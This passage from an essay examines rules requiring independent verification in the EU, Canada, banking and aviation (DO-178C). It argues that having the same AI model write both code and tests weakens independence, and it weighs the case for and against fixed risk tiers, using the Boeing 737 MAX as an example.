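None of the definitions above mentions a second AI model as an independent reviewer, and several exclude it by their wording. The EU requires two "natural persons", the legal term for human beings. Canada asks for qualified experts. The bank guidance refers to individuals, and although it lets a bank compare one model with another as part of validation, the challenge must still come from people. Tam's non-binding proposal for statistical offices counts a different provider's model as a stronger check than a fresh session of the same model.

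DO-178C is the most permissive of these rules because it allows a tool to replace a human verifier. A team that relies on a tool's output without checking it must usually qualify the tool first, which means showing that it works reliably. LDRA, which sells such tools, argues that they can reduce human bias and make verification more objective. That claim is easiest to accept for a tool that measures which lines of code the tests have run. A team that uses a language model to judge whether code meets its requirements would need evidence about which errors the model misses, and new evidence for each new version.

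These definitions also have a gap that AI widens. If one engineer has Claude write the code for a flight display and a colleague in another department has Claude write the tests, the team can claim independence because two people did the work. But if both accept Claude's output without much thought, the result is close to a fresh-context review by the same model, and the same misreading of the requirements can enter both the code and the tests. The same problem arises when a reviewer at a US agency pastes an impact assessment into the model that drafted it.

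Rule-makers could close much of this gap without banning AI from reviews. They could require both the producer and the reviewer to record which models they used, and require at least one piece of evidence that neither model created. For the flight display, this evidence might be a recording from a real flight with known readings. The evidence requirement matters more, because models from different developers also share errors.

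### The case for fixed tiers

With a fixed tier, a team knows what checking it needs before the work starts. It can reserve an expert's time and can't decide in the last week that the expert is unnecessary. The National Academies recommend more independent verification when an undiscovered error would be expensive, especially if the changes are large and deadlines are critical. They add that managers under deadline and budget pressure often cut verification instead. A rule makes such a cut visible because somebody has to ask for an exception.

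Tiers are also easy to enforce. An inspector can check in a few minutes whether a second person signed off on a change, but would need hundreds of known errors to tell whether the two reviewers miss errors independently. Butler and Finelli showed that nobody can collect enough data to do this for aircraft software, so engineers have to rely on something they can observe.

Another advantage is that a tier based on subject matter doesn't depend on a risk rating from the producer or a classifier. An example is a rule that a person reads every change to billing code.

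### The case against them

Risk tiers are coarse, partly because they are usually based on the harm from a single error. A refund that is €30 too high would probably fall in a low tier, but at 40 such refunds a day, the shop would lose €438,000 in a year. AI makes this weakness worse because one misunderstanding can affect thousands of outputs that each look harmless. Tiers would be better if they also reflected how often an error could repeat before anyone noticed it.

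The people who assign the risk tier often also pay for the extra checking, which gives them a reason to choose a low tier. Federal agencies, Canadian departments and European AI developers all make the first classification themselves. Most may do it honestly but can still make serious errors.

Boeing's 737 MAX is a well-known example. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing's safety assessment had rated an unintended activation of MCAS, a flight control function, as "major", two steps below catastrophic. Boeing based the rating on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise the problem and respond correctly. MCAS then contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The assumption about pilots needed an independent check. More independent checks of the code might not have prevented the crashes, because the software largely did what its designers had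 specified. Rules that tie independence to risk can't provide the check that was needed if reviewers accept the risk rating without question.

There is also little direct evidence that tiers reduce errors. DO-178C has long been used in aviation, but aircraft also have backup systems, trained pilots and detailed accident investigations, so a good safety record can't show how much the independence requirements contribute. In a report published by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, NASA researchers set out to write down why meeting the standard's objectives should make software safe enough. They had to reconstruct parts of the argument because the standard only implies them.

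A direct test would give some projects the checks for their tier and others the same number of hours of checking, assigned in another way, then count the errors that reached users. The MASAI trial made a similar comparison for mammograms, but it needed more than 100,000 women. Such a trial would be feasible for code reviews in a large company, where thousands of changes merge every day, but catastrophic software failures are far too rare to study this way.
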